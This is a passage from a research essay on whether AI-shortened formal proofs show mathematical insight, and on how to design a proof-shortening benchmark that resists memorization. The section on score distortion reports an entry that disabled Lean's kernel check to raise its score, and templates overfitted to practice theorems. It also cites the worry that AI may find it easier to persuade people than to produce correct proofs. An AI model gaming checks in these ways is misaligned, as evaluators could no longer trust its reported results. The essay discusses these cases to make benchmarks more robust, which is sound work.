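The best evidence that people prefer shorter mathematics comes from equations. Sa and colleagues had 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates compare twenty equations. For the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's predicted beauty score by 0.89, nearly a quarter of the distance between the most and least beautiful equations. The undergraduates showed a similar effect, and the Chinese mathematicians showed a weaker one that could have been due to chance. But the short equations included Euler's identity and the Pythagorean theorem, and Sa and colleagues did not measure how much of their appeal came from familiarity. They also did not test whether length mattered for the eight proofs.

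Johnson and Steinerberger also asked 300 people, most of them without advanced mathematical training, to rate the four arguments for beauty and for nine qualities adapted from Hardy. They excluded 94 who failed a comprehension check. With the other qualities held constant, an extra point for elegance was associated with 0.68 more points for beauty, and an extra point for simplicity with only 0.05. The first figure isn't very informative because "elegant" and "beautiful" are so close in meaning, and including elegance may have hidden some of the effect of simplicity. The two arguments rated simplest on average were also the two rated most beautiful, but four arguments are far too few to establish a pattern.

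A shorter proof may be somewhat more likely to please, but by elegance mathematicians seem to mean mostly ingenuity, surprise and the sense of having understood. The evidence is thinnest for machine proofs, because most of these studies used published mathematics that people had written and polished, and a Lean script full of automatic tactics reads very differently. The language model that judged *Proof-Refactor*'s output rated quality rather than beauty. Whether its 75% agreement with human reviewers is good depends on how often two mathematicians would agree with each other, and at least on beauty, they might not agree much more often than that.

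## Whether a shorter proof shows understanding

A proof can show that its author understood something even if no mathematician finds it elegant. The case for using short proofs as evidence of understanding therefore doesn't depend on taste. It goes like this:

1. To understand something is to have a short description from which the details follow.
2. A proof much shorter than the old one has to use structure that the old proof missed.
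3. So a system that finds such a proof has grasped that structure.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin is the best-known defender of the idea that understanding something means finding a short description of it. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and the smaller the program, the better the theory. He credits the philosopher Leibniz with noticing in 1686 that for any finite set of points, even random ones, there is an equation that fits them. Finding a law therefore means little unless the law is simpler than the points. A program that only prints the facts is as long as the facts and explains nothing. For Chaitin, "comprehension is compression", and the amount of compression measures how well someone understands.

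Statisticians have a similar rule for choosing between hypotheses, called minimum description length. In the simple version that *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimizes

```
L(H) + L(D|H)
```

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. Suppose the data are a thousand digits that repeat 142857, with three misprints. The hypothesis "repeat 142857" takes a few bits, and a list of the misprints takes a few more, so the total is far smaller than a thousand digits.

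For proofs, H could be a set of lemmas and D the proofs that use them. In the earlier proof of P(1024), the ten lemmas take twenty steps and the conclusion takes one. Anyone can cut a proof to one line by moving it into the library, but then L(H) grows by about as much as L(D|H) shrinks. The result depends on how one encodes the hypothesis, which for proofs includes whether to count symbols, steps or something else. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where one has to decide how finely to round the parameters.

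*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) applies the principle to AI-written proofs. Stan Letovsky's doctoral thesis in the 1980s was about what it means to understand a program. His software looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a call to a library. He hoped the shorter result would be easier to understand. He now suggests judging how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library, so that known concepts such as groups add nothing to its size. Removing repetition inside the proof would shrink it further. Letovsky expects readers to object that comprehensibility can't be as simple as size, and answers that qualities like elegance and symmetry often reduce size too. The survey in which mathematicians' ratings of "beautiful" and "minimal" were almost unrelated is weak evidence against that answer.

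Chaitin's idea fits theories better than it fits proofs. In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, Chaitin explains that mathematics compresses theorems into axioms. A short program can start from the axioms and list all their consequences, each with a proof. By Chaitin's measure, this program compresses the theorems about as well as the axioms allow, but it doesn't distinguish deep theorems from trivial ones, and it could run for longer than the age of the universe before reaching either. Chaitin (2002) accepts this in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, saying that minimum information matters more than minimum time. But a proof is valuable largely because it saves time, since anyone who has the axioms and the theorem could find the proof by searching for long enough. An account of what it means to understand a proof therefore has to include time as well as information.

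### Short proofs found by search

The program SGCD found a shorter proof than Łukasiewicz or Meredith had, in a few seconds of systematic search. It would be odd to conclude that the program understood the theorem better than Meredith did. A system can find structure without understanding it, so finding a shorter proof doesn't imply understanding.

A defender can reply that the amount of searching matters. If a proof has twenty steps and each step offers ten choices, there are 10²⁰ candidates. A system that finds the proof within a thousand attempts must have had a way to rule out nearly all of the candidates. That might be a grasp of the structure, but it might also be a restriction supplied by people or a memory of the answer.

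Language models often combine intuition with search. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes how an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. The AI seems to have combined intuition from training with extensive search. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that someone looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until one works, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Shortening a formal proof is more like looking for a counterexample in this respect, because Lean rejects the failures and a failed attempt uses only computing time. ProofOptimizer relied on this, making thousands of attempts per proof.

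Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, has proposed a measure that takes search into account. It appears in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), where nine mathematicians simplify the OpenAI model's disproof and comment on it. Gowers asks how complex a proof a system can find. By complexity he means roughly the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. An expert can always do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers adjusts the measure to something like

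```
2ᵏ + t
```

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once the hint is known. A 10-bit hint saves the expert only 1,024 trials, while a 40-bit hint saves about a trillion.

Gowers imagines a book of generic hints in which the most useful ones have the shortest codes. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This takes one bit to write down, but Gowers thinks it should count for more, because almost everyone believed the conjecture. An expert who gave it a 5% chance of being false would gain about 4.3 bits from learning that it was false. Another generic hint could lead an expert from Erdős's square grid, whose points are the Gaussian integers, to similar grids in larger number systems. Will Sawin suggested a third, more specific hint, to use a sequence of ever larger number systems while keeping the primes involved small.

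Gowers guesses that all the hints together would be fairly short. He expects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related problem, about how few different distances n points can determine, would need much longer hints because it brought several surprising ideas into the subject. He admits that he is "speculating wildly". When he first heard of the result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, which worried him. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer getting lucky with a counterexample.

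Sawin's comments make pure luck less plausible. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the system is worthwhile. The improvement appears only when the number systems themselves keep growing, so a search that followed small improvements would have had none to guide it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, six months later, could not have come from a lucky example, because it had to rule out every possible exception.

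Gowers's measure can also apply to shortening, as the size of the hint an expert with the old proof would need to find the new one. An expert needs no hint to delete unused steps. GPT-6.1 Sol's 27-token proof of Putnam 1964 B2 depends on noticing one theorem in mathlib. Mathlib has about 285,000 theorems, so naming one takes about 18 bits, and a program could try them all. The rewrite looks like the result of insight, and may be, but a machine could have found it without any. The size of the hint depends heavily on the expert, though, and Gowers gives no procedure for calculating it.

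### Waste in the old proof

The second premise, that a much shorter proof must use structure the old one didn't, is false whenever the old proof is badly written. Language models greatly shortened AI-written competition proofs but hardly shortened those in mathlib, so a large reduction may reflect the quality of the original proof more than the system's insight.

One reply is that some waste in a proof is hard to recognize. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture needs number systems with very many numbers of absolute value 1, because each of these produces many pairs of points one unit apart. These numbers come from suitable primes. The OpenAI model used t different ordinary primes once each, which contributes a factor of 2ᵗ for each dimension of the system. This factor must exceed a quantity that depends on the system, and every extra prime restricts the choice of system, so the model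 needed a careful argument that 2ᵗ grows fast enough.

After reading the model's proof, Sawin saw that a single prime is enough. Using the prime's powers up to the kth contributes a factor of k + 1, and raising k puts no further conditions on the number system, so k can be as large as needed. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

Sawin's change removed waste too, but no linter could have made it, because every line of the original was in use. Finding it required knowing what the many primes were for and seeing that something simpler would do the same job. The same is probably true of the parts of the Riemann proof that Sernau and Claude had to replace with new arguments. So the objection means that we can't infer insight from the percentage saved and have to look at what was removed.

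### Short proofs that hide the reason, long ones that give it

Zagier's one-sentence proof leaves most readers wondering why the theorem is true, and a call to omega shows none of the reasoning. If the shortest proof doesn't explain why a theorem is true, finding it can't show that the system knows why.

For omega, a defender of the compression argument can answer that proof length was measured wrongly. Omega's certificate is longer than the explicit proof, so a count that included the certificate would favour the explicit proof, which gives the reasons. This answer doesn't work for Zagier's proof, which is short even with its missing checks filled in. There the defender has to say that understanding belongs to the author rather than the text. Zagier presumably understood the two squares theorem very well, whether or not his readers understood his one-sentence proof. But then the evidence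 for understanding has to come from what else the author can do, not from the short proof alone.

An author who understands a proof may still write it out at length. A good textbook, for example, spends pages on an argument that a research paper gives in a paragraph. The OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was more complicated than Sawin's version, but it contained the idea that mathematicians had missed for decades. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, says that AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating solutions. Their output is often cryptic and needlessly complicated, but may still contain "genuinely novel and important ideas".

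A system that understands a theorem may still write a long proof because nobody asked it to be brief. A poor score on a shortening test is therefore weak evidence that understanding is missing. This doesn't refute the argument that a short proof shows understanding, since that argument is only about short proofs. A fairer test would ask for the shortest proof the system can find.

### Mathematicians and the question "why?"

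In 2026 mathematicians raised a broader objection to machine proofs of any length. Radziwill, for example, complained that the Riemann proof doesn't answer "why?". According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks proof by Lean code concentrates on manipulating symbols. A proof is valid if its symbols follow the rules, but he sees answering "why?" as the aim of mathematics and all science.

In September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medalists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted on his blog. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They explain that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear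 that AI companies are now pursuing the proxy for its own sake.

The letter doesn't discuss shortening tests, but its reasoning also applies to them. Simplifying a proof has been a sign of understanding because people had to understand a proof to simplify it. A machine that simplifies proofs without understanding them would weaken that connection, just as machines that solve problems have weakened the connection between solutions and insight.

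Not everyone accepts the letter's priorities. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he considers both attitudes legitimate. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees with the signatories that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the standard for understanding changes. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages, and Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively too.

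These critics are mainly concerned with whether people understand the mathematics, while the compression argument is about whether the machine does. A model might understand a proof perfectly without teaching mathematicians anything, and mathematicians could learn a great deal from a short proof found by blind search. Cohn thinks that even a very clear proof provides only a small part of a reader's understanding, since readers have to explore the ideas for themselves. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI does criticize the models themselves. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), he says their weakness is understanding why "we're doing what we're doing", meaning the purpose of solving a problem within a larger programme of research. A shortening test gives the system its purpose in advance, so it can't reveal this weakness.

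### Three claims about insight

"The shorter proof shows insight" can mean that the proof contains an insight, that the system had the insight, or that the system could use it again. Each claim needs its own evidence.

**The new proof contains an insight.** Mathematicians can judge this by comparing the two proofs, without knowing who or what wrote them. They would look for an idea that the old proof lacked, and ask whether it explains something or leads to other results. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance disproof, asks of any AI proof whether it has "taught us something new about the problem". Bloom's answer here is a qualified yes, because the disproof shows that deep number theory has more to contribute to such problems than people suspected, but provides no new geometric tools. Mathematicians can use a drop in token count to choose which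 proofs to examine, but they still have to read those proofs to judge whether they contain an insight.

Evidence that the system itself had the insight has to come from how it found the proof, including the number of attempts it made and any ideas people supplied. The OpenAI model's written reasoning is unusually helpful here. The model wrote that the best arrangements of points might need number systems of enormous degree, and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". It added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." So it stated the key idea before it had the proof, which blind search would not have done. Other parts of the record suggest a less complete grasp. The model built its number systems in steps of degree three, apparently to avoid "nuisances" with steps of degree two, but Alon and colleagues found degree two slightly simpler. Gowers also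 warns that the displayed reasoning may leave out much of the model's actual thinking.

Follow-up questions can add to this evidence. Moradifam (2026) writes in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a student can now hand in a correct solution with a fluent explanation without having developed any of the reasoning, and suggests oral examinations with follow-up questions. One could examine a model in the same way by changing the theorem. A system that understood the Gaussian-integer proof of the two squares theorem should predict that the argument still works with √−2 in place of i but fails with √−5, and identify the step that fails. The questions have to be new, because the model's training data could contain answers to the standard ones.

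**The system could use the insight again.** Gowers gives a good example from his own childhood. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes, then at the differences between those:

```
0    1    8    27    64
  1    7    19    37
    6    12    18
       6     6
```

He found by experiment that taking repeated differences of nth powers always ends in the constant n!, which is 6 for cubes. This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem. But when he later studied difference sequences and polynomials at a more advanced level, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. His work on this different topic was the evidence that he had learned something from the failed attempt.

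A test of whether a system understands its short proof would use new theorems, including some that the same idea helps to prove and some where the idea looks promising but fails. A system that understands the idea should do better than an otherwise identical one that never found the short proof. The tester would also have to specify what counts as the system, because a language model normally keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone saves its notes or trains it on the results. Otherwise, it may have to find the same insight again in a later session.

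One version of minimum description length suits this question. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* calls it the prequential code and notes that it doesn't require describing the hypothesis. It encodes each item using what the system has learned from earlier ones, so later items take fewer bits if the system has found structure that carries over. To apply this to proofs, one would give the system a series of related theorems and see whether it needs fewer attempts on later ones. The work on lemmas includes a partial example, since training on the theorems REFACTOR extracted helped a prover with new problems. LEGO-Prover, by contrast, hardly ever reused the lemmas it had stored.

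## Whether a shortening test resists memorization, and how to score one

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so researchers test for memorization indirectly. They change familiar problems and see whether scores fall, or they use problems whose solutions nobody has published.

### Altered and unpublished problems

Including a test just once in a model's training data can be enough to affect the model. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers added copies of MATH, a collection of competition problems, to models' training data. With a single copy, the models predicted the test problems better than they could have after any amount of training without them, by the researchers' estimate. The researchers leave open whether harder problems would take more copies.

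*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a direct check for recall. The tester gives a model the first part of a problem, for example 60% of its text, and sees whether the model can complete the wording or state the answer. People usually can't solve a problem from only part of its statement, so a model that often succeeds has probably seen the problems before.

Other tests alter the problem. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) changes the variables, constants and wording of Putnam competition problems while trying to keep them equally hard. It cites an earlier study that varied the numbers in MATH problems and found a significant gap between models' scores on the original and varied versions. A model that had worked out the originals should have done about as well on the variations.

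Stronger models seem to depend less on the wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies thirteen mechanical changes to the text of problems from the AIME, an American school competition. Of the eight models tested, the leading ones mostly kept their scores, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The steady scores are more informative than the losses, which are hard to interpret because scrambled text is harder to read even for a model that has memorized nothing.

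In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) ran a similar experiment in Lean with the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 exercises that derive arithmetic from axioms. Li replaced names such as "add" with random strings and let the models use only basic tactics and earlier theorems. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems than they had with the original names. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant drop, though with five attempts per theorem the experiment could have missed a small one. All five models took longer. Li points out that the renamed theorems still have the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognize. Renaming therefore guards against recall of a proof's text better than against recall of its argument.

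Unpublished problems are a better defence against both. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the First Proof project, which collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (June 2026) that the best of four AI systems had solved six of ten. Recall still helped several systems, which solved one problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result. Some of their solutions copied phrases from that paper line by line without citing it. Lauren Williams, a member of the First Proof team, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

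The third batch followed in October. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten new problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine, both with web search. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because the problems and the marking changed. Still, systems that solve most of a set of unpublished problems can't be reciting the solutions, although they may be recalling many parts of them.

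### Shorter than any proof on record

The argument that a model can't have copied a proof shorter than any on record holds only if the record is complete. Even then, it shows only that the model didn't copy the whole text.

Records of which mathematical problems have been solved are often incomplete. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which researchers used the model to find published solutions. Another Erdős problem, number 397, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for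 Mathematical Research* (2026).

If experts can overlook a complete solution to a problem they list as open, they can easily overlook a shorter proof of a theorem they consider settled. Searching the literature helps but can't rule out an earlier proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions found none for that problem, but says one might still exist.

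The short proof may also exist only in prose. Putnam solutions have circulated for decades, while most Lean proofs of the same problems are recent and long. A model that has memorized a short printed solution could translate it into Lean and produce a shorter proof than any formal one on record. For competition problems, this seems to me the most likely way to pass the test by recall.

The model could also copy a shorter proof from a later version of mathlib. A test has to fix one version, but the model may have trained on a newer one in which a contributor had already shortened the proof. The model would then appear to set a record. Testers can check for such changes because mathlib's history is public. *RLMEval* (2025), a benchmark of 613 theorems from six Lean projects, acknowledges a similar risk, and its makers plan to keep replacing the projects with newer ones.

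Even when a proof is new, a library lemma may contain most of the argument. GPT-6.1 Sol's 27-token proof of a Putnam problem was short because it cited the right mathlib theorem, and knowing that such a theorem exists depends partly on memory. *MathlibLemma* (2026), which tests models on small missing lemmas without letting them search the library, acknowledges that this setting "conflates reasoning with recall".

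A model can also assemble a new proof from memorized shortening tricks. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (Cheng, 2026) describes an entry to a competition for shortening Lean proofs. One of its tricks saves several tokens by replacing a pattern that names every part of a hypothesis `t` with `t.2.1`, which picks out one part and counts as a single token. Cheng says that several of the easiest rewrites don't change the idea of the proof, and a program applies many of them without a language model. Rao and colleagues, who entered the same competition, gave their model a list of thirty such tricks, and its score rose by only 0.14 points out of 100, which is within the noise. The model may already have learned most of the tricks.

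Finally, a record means little if nobody has tried to break it. The competition Lean Refactor Arena asks people proposing theorems, on its *Contributing* page, for proofs that are long and take a lot of compute to check, because short ones "leave no slack". That makes sense for a competition, but it selects baselines with plenty of waste. Rao and colleagues cut proofs from PutnamBench by an average of 96% and proofs from CSLib, a computer science library, by 71%. They used the same model, budget and rules for both, so the difference must come largely from the proofs.

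### Reproving Euclid

Euclid's *Elements* is about as widely published as mathematics gets. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models reprove all 465 of its propositions and compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

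The model attempted each proposition in a fresh session. It received the statement, Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions (general axioms, such as that the whole is greater than the part), and the statements of the earlier propositions, but not Heath's proof. It had to write a proof and list everything it cited.

Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two proofs' citations by dividing the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C, and the other cites B, C and D, they share two of four items, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap averaged about 0.37 between Opus's proofs and Heath's, and about 0.68 between two runs of Opus.

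An AI judge also compared the arguments themselves. Human experts checked all the errors it reported in Opus's proofs and a sample of 18 that it said took a different route. They agreed about all 18, though they found four borderline. The table gives the final classification, after Opus had redone 26 faulty proofs:

| Proofs by | Same citations as Heath | Same route, different detail | Different route | Mean length in words |
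|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | | | | 314 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, three runs | 4.6% | 68.2% | 27.2% | 568 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% | 702 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% | 375 |

The models have almost certainly read the *Elements*, probably in many editions, but they weren't reciting Heath's text, since they reproduced his citations for at most 6% of the propositions. The low overlap exaggerates how different the arguments are, though. Heath often leaves definitions, postulates and common notions implicit. They make up 13% of his citations, compared with about 40% of Opus's. Most of the time the models followed Heath's argument and spelled out more of it.

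A model that remembered the outline of each proof and filled in the details would produce this pattern. A model that remembered nothing might produce it too, because the rules allowed only Euclid's own tools, and a simple proposition may have only one natural proof with those tools. The share of Opus's proofs that took a different route rose from 10% where Heath's proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest. A different route doesn't establish originality either, because editors and commentators have been offering alternatives to Euclid's proofs for two thousand years, and a model could have learned one of them.

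The agreement between runs is little evidence about recall, since all three used the same model and instructions. It also doesn't establish a general difference between AI and people, because Heath is the only human source and two human authors might differ from each other just as much. Aryal measured how much parts of mathlib differ from the rest of it, which gave a better baseline for AI-written Lean proofs.

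The study also can't show whether the models could shorten Euclid's proofs, because nobody asked them to. Every model's proofs were longer than Heath's on average, but GPT-6 Astra's were only 19% longer, even though it took a different route most often. To test recall more directly, one could withhold a proposition that the familiar proof needs, along with everything that depends on it, and ask for a short proof from what remains. Wos similarly blocked steps of known proofs to make OTTER find new proofs.

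### Calculating a score

The figures in this example are invented. A theorem has a baseline proof of 1,000 tokens, and an automatic clean-up program reduces it to 700. The best proof that people have managed has 400. A model finds one with 450. There are at least three ways to express its success:

```
Raw reduction:             (1,000 − 450) / 1,000       = 55%
Gain beyond clean-up:      (700 − 450) / 700           = 36%
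Gap to human proof closed: (700 − 450) / (700 − 400)   = 83%
```

The raw reduction gives the model credit for waste that a simple program could have removed. Padding the baseline with another 1,000 tokens of unused steps would raise the raw reduction to 78% but leave the other two figures unchanged. The gain beyond clean-up still depends on waste that the program misses. The third figure accounts for how much room for improvement people have found, so it is easier to compare between theorems.

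Scoring a proof by the share of the gap it closes can mislead when the gap is small. If the starting proof had 700 tokens and the best human proof had 680, a model's proof of 640 would close 300% of the 20-token gap, though it is only about 6% shorter than the human one. A tester should leave out theorems with very small gaps, or also report the ratio of the model's proof length to the human one.

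That also means the argument about records doesn't apply to it. If the 400-token proof is public, the model may have remembered it imperfectly and produced a 450-token version, so even a score of 83% could come from recall. Only a score above 100% would mean the model had beaten the record, and even then the gaps described above would remain.

### What the score needs

The best remedy is to keep the human proof private. Organizers could ask experienced Lean users to shorten each baseline, record how long they take, and publish nothing until the test is over, as First Proof does with its solutions. A model then could not have copied the 400-token proof from them, though it might still have read the same idea elsewhere. The organizers should take the baselines from several sources, including reviewed mathlib proofs, and choose them before seeing how any model does.

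Organizers also have to choose the clean-up program in advance and run it on both the model's proof and the human proof, because clean-up can noticeably change the score. In Cheng's entry, rewriting without a language model raised the competition score by 9.38 points, about 18% of the total improvement, before the model made any edits.

A language model could do a stricter clean-up. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) describes *ProofRank*, a benchmark of prose proofs in which a strong model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the argument. The benchmark measures waste as the original length divided by the shortened length. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions. The risk for a shortening test is that the cleaning model does change the argument, and so removes what the test is meant to detect.

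A shortening test should specify which library theorems the model can use, as well as the library version. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes a checker that does not run if the code before the theorem already defines it, which prevents circular proofs. But such a check may miss an equivalent result stated differently. Organizers could run the test twice, once with the full library and once without the theorems closest to the target. If the model's proof is 450 tokens long in the first run and 690 in the second, 240 tokens of the saving came from having those theorems available.

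A limit on computation matters because more attempts usually give shorter proofs. Rao and colleagues reran their system on a service that charged half as much. For almost the same money, it checked 13,429 candidate proofs instead of 7,335, and its score rose by about one point. A dollar limit therefore allows more attempts whenever prices fall. Organizers would do better to limit the number of candidates or the amount of text the model generates, and to report the best saving after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, much as red@k does.

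The search for earlier proofs should take place twice. The first search, before the test, covers every version of the relevant libraries and the published literature. The second looks for the particular argument the model used, which is easier because the searchers know what they are looking for. Developers can also search the training data, but the method matters:

- *daVinci-Prover* (2026) counts only exact matches of the statement, after standardizing the text. It found 29 of 2,137 test problems in its training data and left approximate matches for manual review.
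- *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) also removes names and constants from the proofs and compares the remaining sequences of tactics. This can catch a copied proof whose names have changed.

Neither method would reliably catch a prose proof that the model had translated into Lean. Organizers also have to decide whether models may search the web. Milikic and colleagues allowed it, and their system made 37 web requests. In a test for recall, organizers should turn off web search or publish a log of what the model read.

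Experts then have to judge whether the new proof contains a new idea. *From Solvers to Research* describes a good model in First Proof's third batch, where thirty experts reviewed anonymized solutions and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. For a shortening test, they would read the old and new proofs side by side in random order and say whether either contains an idea that the other lacks. The studies of beauty suggest that comparing pairs also suits mathematicians better than rating proofs one at a time. Both proofs would first need rewriting in a common style, because an expert might otherwise recognize the machine's proof by features such as the constant references to definitions in the Euclid experiment.

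To test whether the insight is reusable, organizers could choose related theorems in advance and keep them secret. A separate prover would attempt them in three conditions: with the frozen library alone, with the model's new lemmas added, and with the same number of lemmas from the baseline proof added instead. If the baseline's lemmas help just as much, the model hasn't found anything more useful than what the baseline proof already contained. The comparison needs many theorems, because a prover's success on any one depends partly on luck.

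These results should be reported separately. One proof could close 120% of the gap through golfing tricks and contain no new idea, while another could close 20% and contain a lemma that proves ten other theorems. An average would give the two proofs similar scores.

### How optimizing the score would distort it

Cheng's account of the competition describes an earlier version of the system that had 27 kinds of rewrite for making proofs less work to check. Of these, 23 were templates copied from individual practice proofs. These templates raised the average score on the practice theorems from 90.9 to 91.5 but had no effect on theorems the system hadn't seen, so Cheng deleted them. They amounted to memorization of the practice theorems, even though no model had been trained on them.

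The competition's final set may contain a milder version of the same effect. Thirteen of its 60 theorems had already appeared in the practice set. Cheng's system scored 91.3 on these and 84.9 on the other 47, and Rao and colleagues' system scored 92.2 and 86.8. Neither report can separate the effect of practice from the effect of the new theorems being harder.

Cheng also tested a setting that turns off Lean's kernel check on four of the theorems. The competition's scoring system accepted the entries, and the scoreboard showed 87.13 with the setting and 86.24 without it. Cheng then withdrew the entries that used it. An automated search for higher scores will eventually try settings like this, even if nobody intends it to.

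Each part of the score would encourage a different distortion. Rewarding short text favours opaque calls to automatic tactics. Comparing models with a human proof gives organizers who want impressive results a reason to choose a weak one. A developer who knows which clean-up program the organizers use can't change the 700 tokens, but can train the model on theorems where that program does badly.

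Expert ratings are harder to exploit, but it can still be done. Petrov and colleagues found that changing the prompt could make proofs more concise, less reliant on calculation or easier to follow, often with some loss of correctness. A developer could use the same method to make a routine proof read like an insightful one. Melanie Matchett Wood, who commented on the unit distance disproof with Alon and colleagues, expects that convincing people that it has a proof will often be easier for AI than producing a correct one. Lean removes the risk of an incorrect proof, but it doesn't check claims about what is new in a correct one. Wood also notes that the model's paper failed to credit closely related ideas in the literature.

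The test also becomes less reliable once the organizers publish the short proofs, because later models can train on them and a higher score the following year may reflect recall. Each round would need new theorems, new human proofs and new related theorems for the lemma test.

### Existing benchmarks

No existing benchmark does all of this. The Lean Refactor Arena comes closest to the automatic part. Its score for each entry averages three percentages: how much shorter the proof is, how much less work Lean needs to process it, and what share of the listed Lean versions accept it. Returning the baseline unchanged scores 33.33. First Proof is the closest match for the human part, though its problems require new proofs instead of shorter ones.

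| Part of the score | Lean Refactor Arena | First Proof, third batch |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline proof | A long existing Lean proof | None |
| Clean-up before scoring | No | Not applicable |
| Frozen library | Yes | Not applicable |
| Limit on computation | $3 per theorem, or four GPUs for 48 hours | 24 hours, one attempt |
| Human proof for comparison | No | Unpublished solutions |
| Earlier proofs | Entrants must start from the supplied proof | Experts score attribution |
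| Blind expert ratings | No | Yes |
| New lemmas tested on other theorems | No, and the rules forbid separate lemmas | No |

*ProofRank* measures waste in prose proofs, but Petrov and colleagues treat conciseness as something readers need, not as a sign of insight. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* accepts any correct proof and explicitly disregards whether the code is readable or reusable.

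The main difficulty in combining the two halves would be the number of experts required. First Proof needed thirty experts for ten problems. At the same ratio, the Arena's 60 theorems would need 180, and shortening the baselines by hand would take additional work.
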